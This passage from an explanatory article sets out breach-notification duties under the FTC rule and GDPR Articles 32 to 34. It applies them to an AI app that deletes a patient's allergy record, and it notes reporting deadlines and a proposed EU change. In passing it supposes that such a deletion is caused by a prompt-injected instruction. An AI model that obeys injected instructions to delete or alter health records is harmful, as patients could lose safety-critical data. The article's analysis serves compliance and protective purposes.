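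However, the rule presumes that unauthorised access includes acquisition unless the company has reliable evidence to the contrary. A company that logged every outgoing message and web address may be able to show that no data left the system. A company without those logs may have to treat unauthorised access as a reportable breach. It must then notify users without unreasonable delay and within 60 days, and notify the FTC at the same time if the breach affects at least 500 people.

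#### GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers the deletion most clearly. It defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the destruction, loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access. A deletion caused by an injected instruction probably qualifies even if the attacker never sees the record. A change caused by model error alone is less certain to qualify, because even an accidental change must result from a breach of security.

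Three articles set out the duties:

- **Article 32** requires security suited to the risk, including the ability to protect the integrity of data and restore access to it promptly after an incident. It binds both the organisation that decides how to use the data, called the controller, and any processor that handles it for them.
- **Article 33** gives the controller 72 hours after becoming aware of a breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. A processor must tell the controller without undue delay. The controller must document every breach, even one it doesn't have to report.
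- **Article 34** requires the controller to tell the affected people without undue delay if the risk to them is likely to be high. A missing penicillin allergy would normally meet that test.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the 72-hour deadline to 96 hours and requiring notice to the regulator only for high-risk breaches, so developers should check the current text.

The deadlines differ enough to change how a developer must work. OpenAI took 29 days from documenting the Medicare incident to emailing the agency. The incident involved no known patient records, but a similar delay over a patient's data would meet the 60-day limits in the US and far exceed the GDPR's 72 hours. The 60 days are a maximum, and both US rules also forbid unreasonable delay.

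In the United States, if the developer of a consumer app discovers that the app deleted an allergy from a patient's record but confirms that no data leaked, it may therefore have no duty under either federal notification rule to tell the patient. The clinic has duties under the Security Rule but may never learn of the deletion. To close this gap, a provider can require prompt notice of any unauthorised change as a condition of write access.
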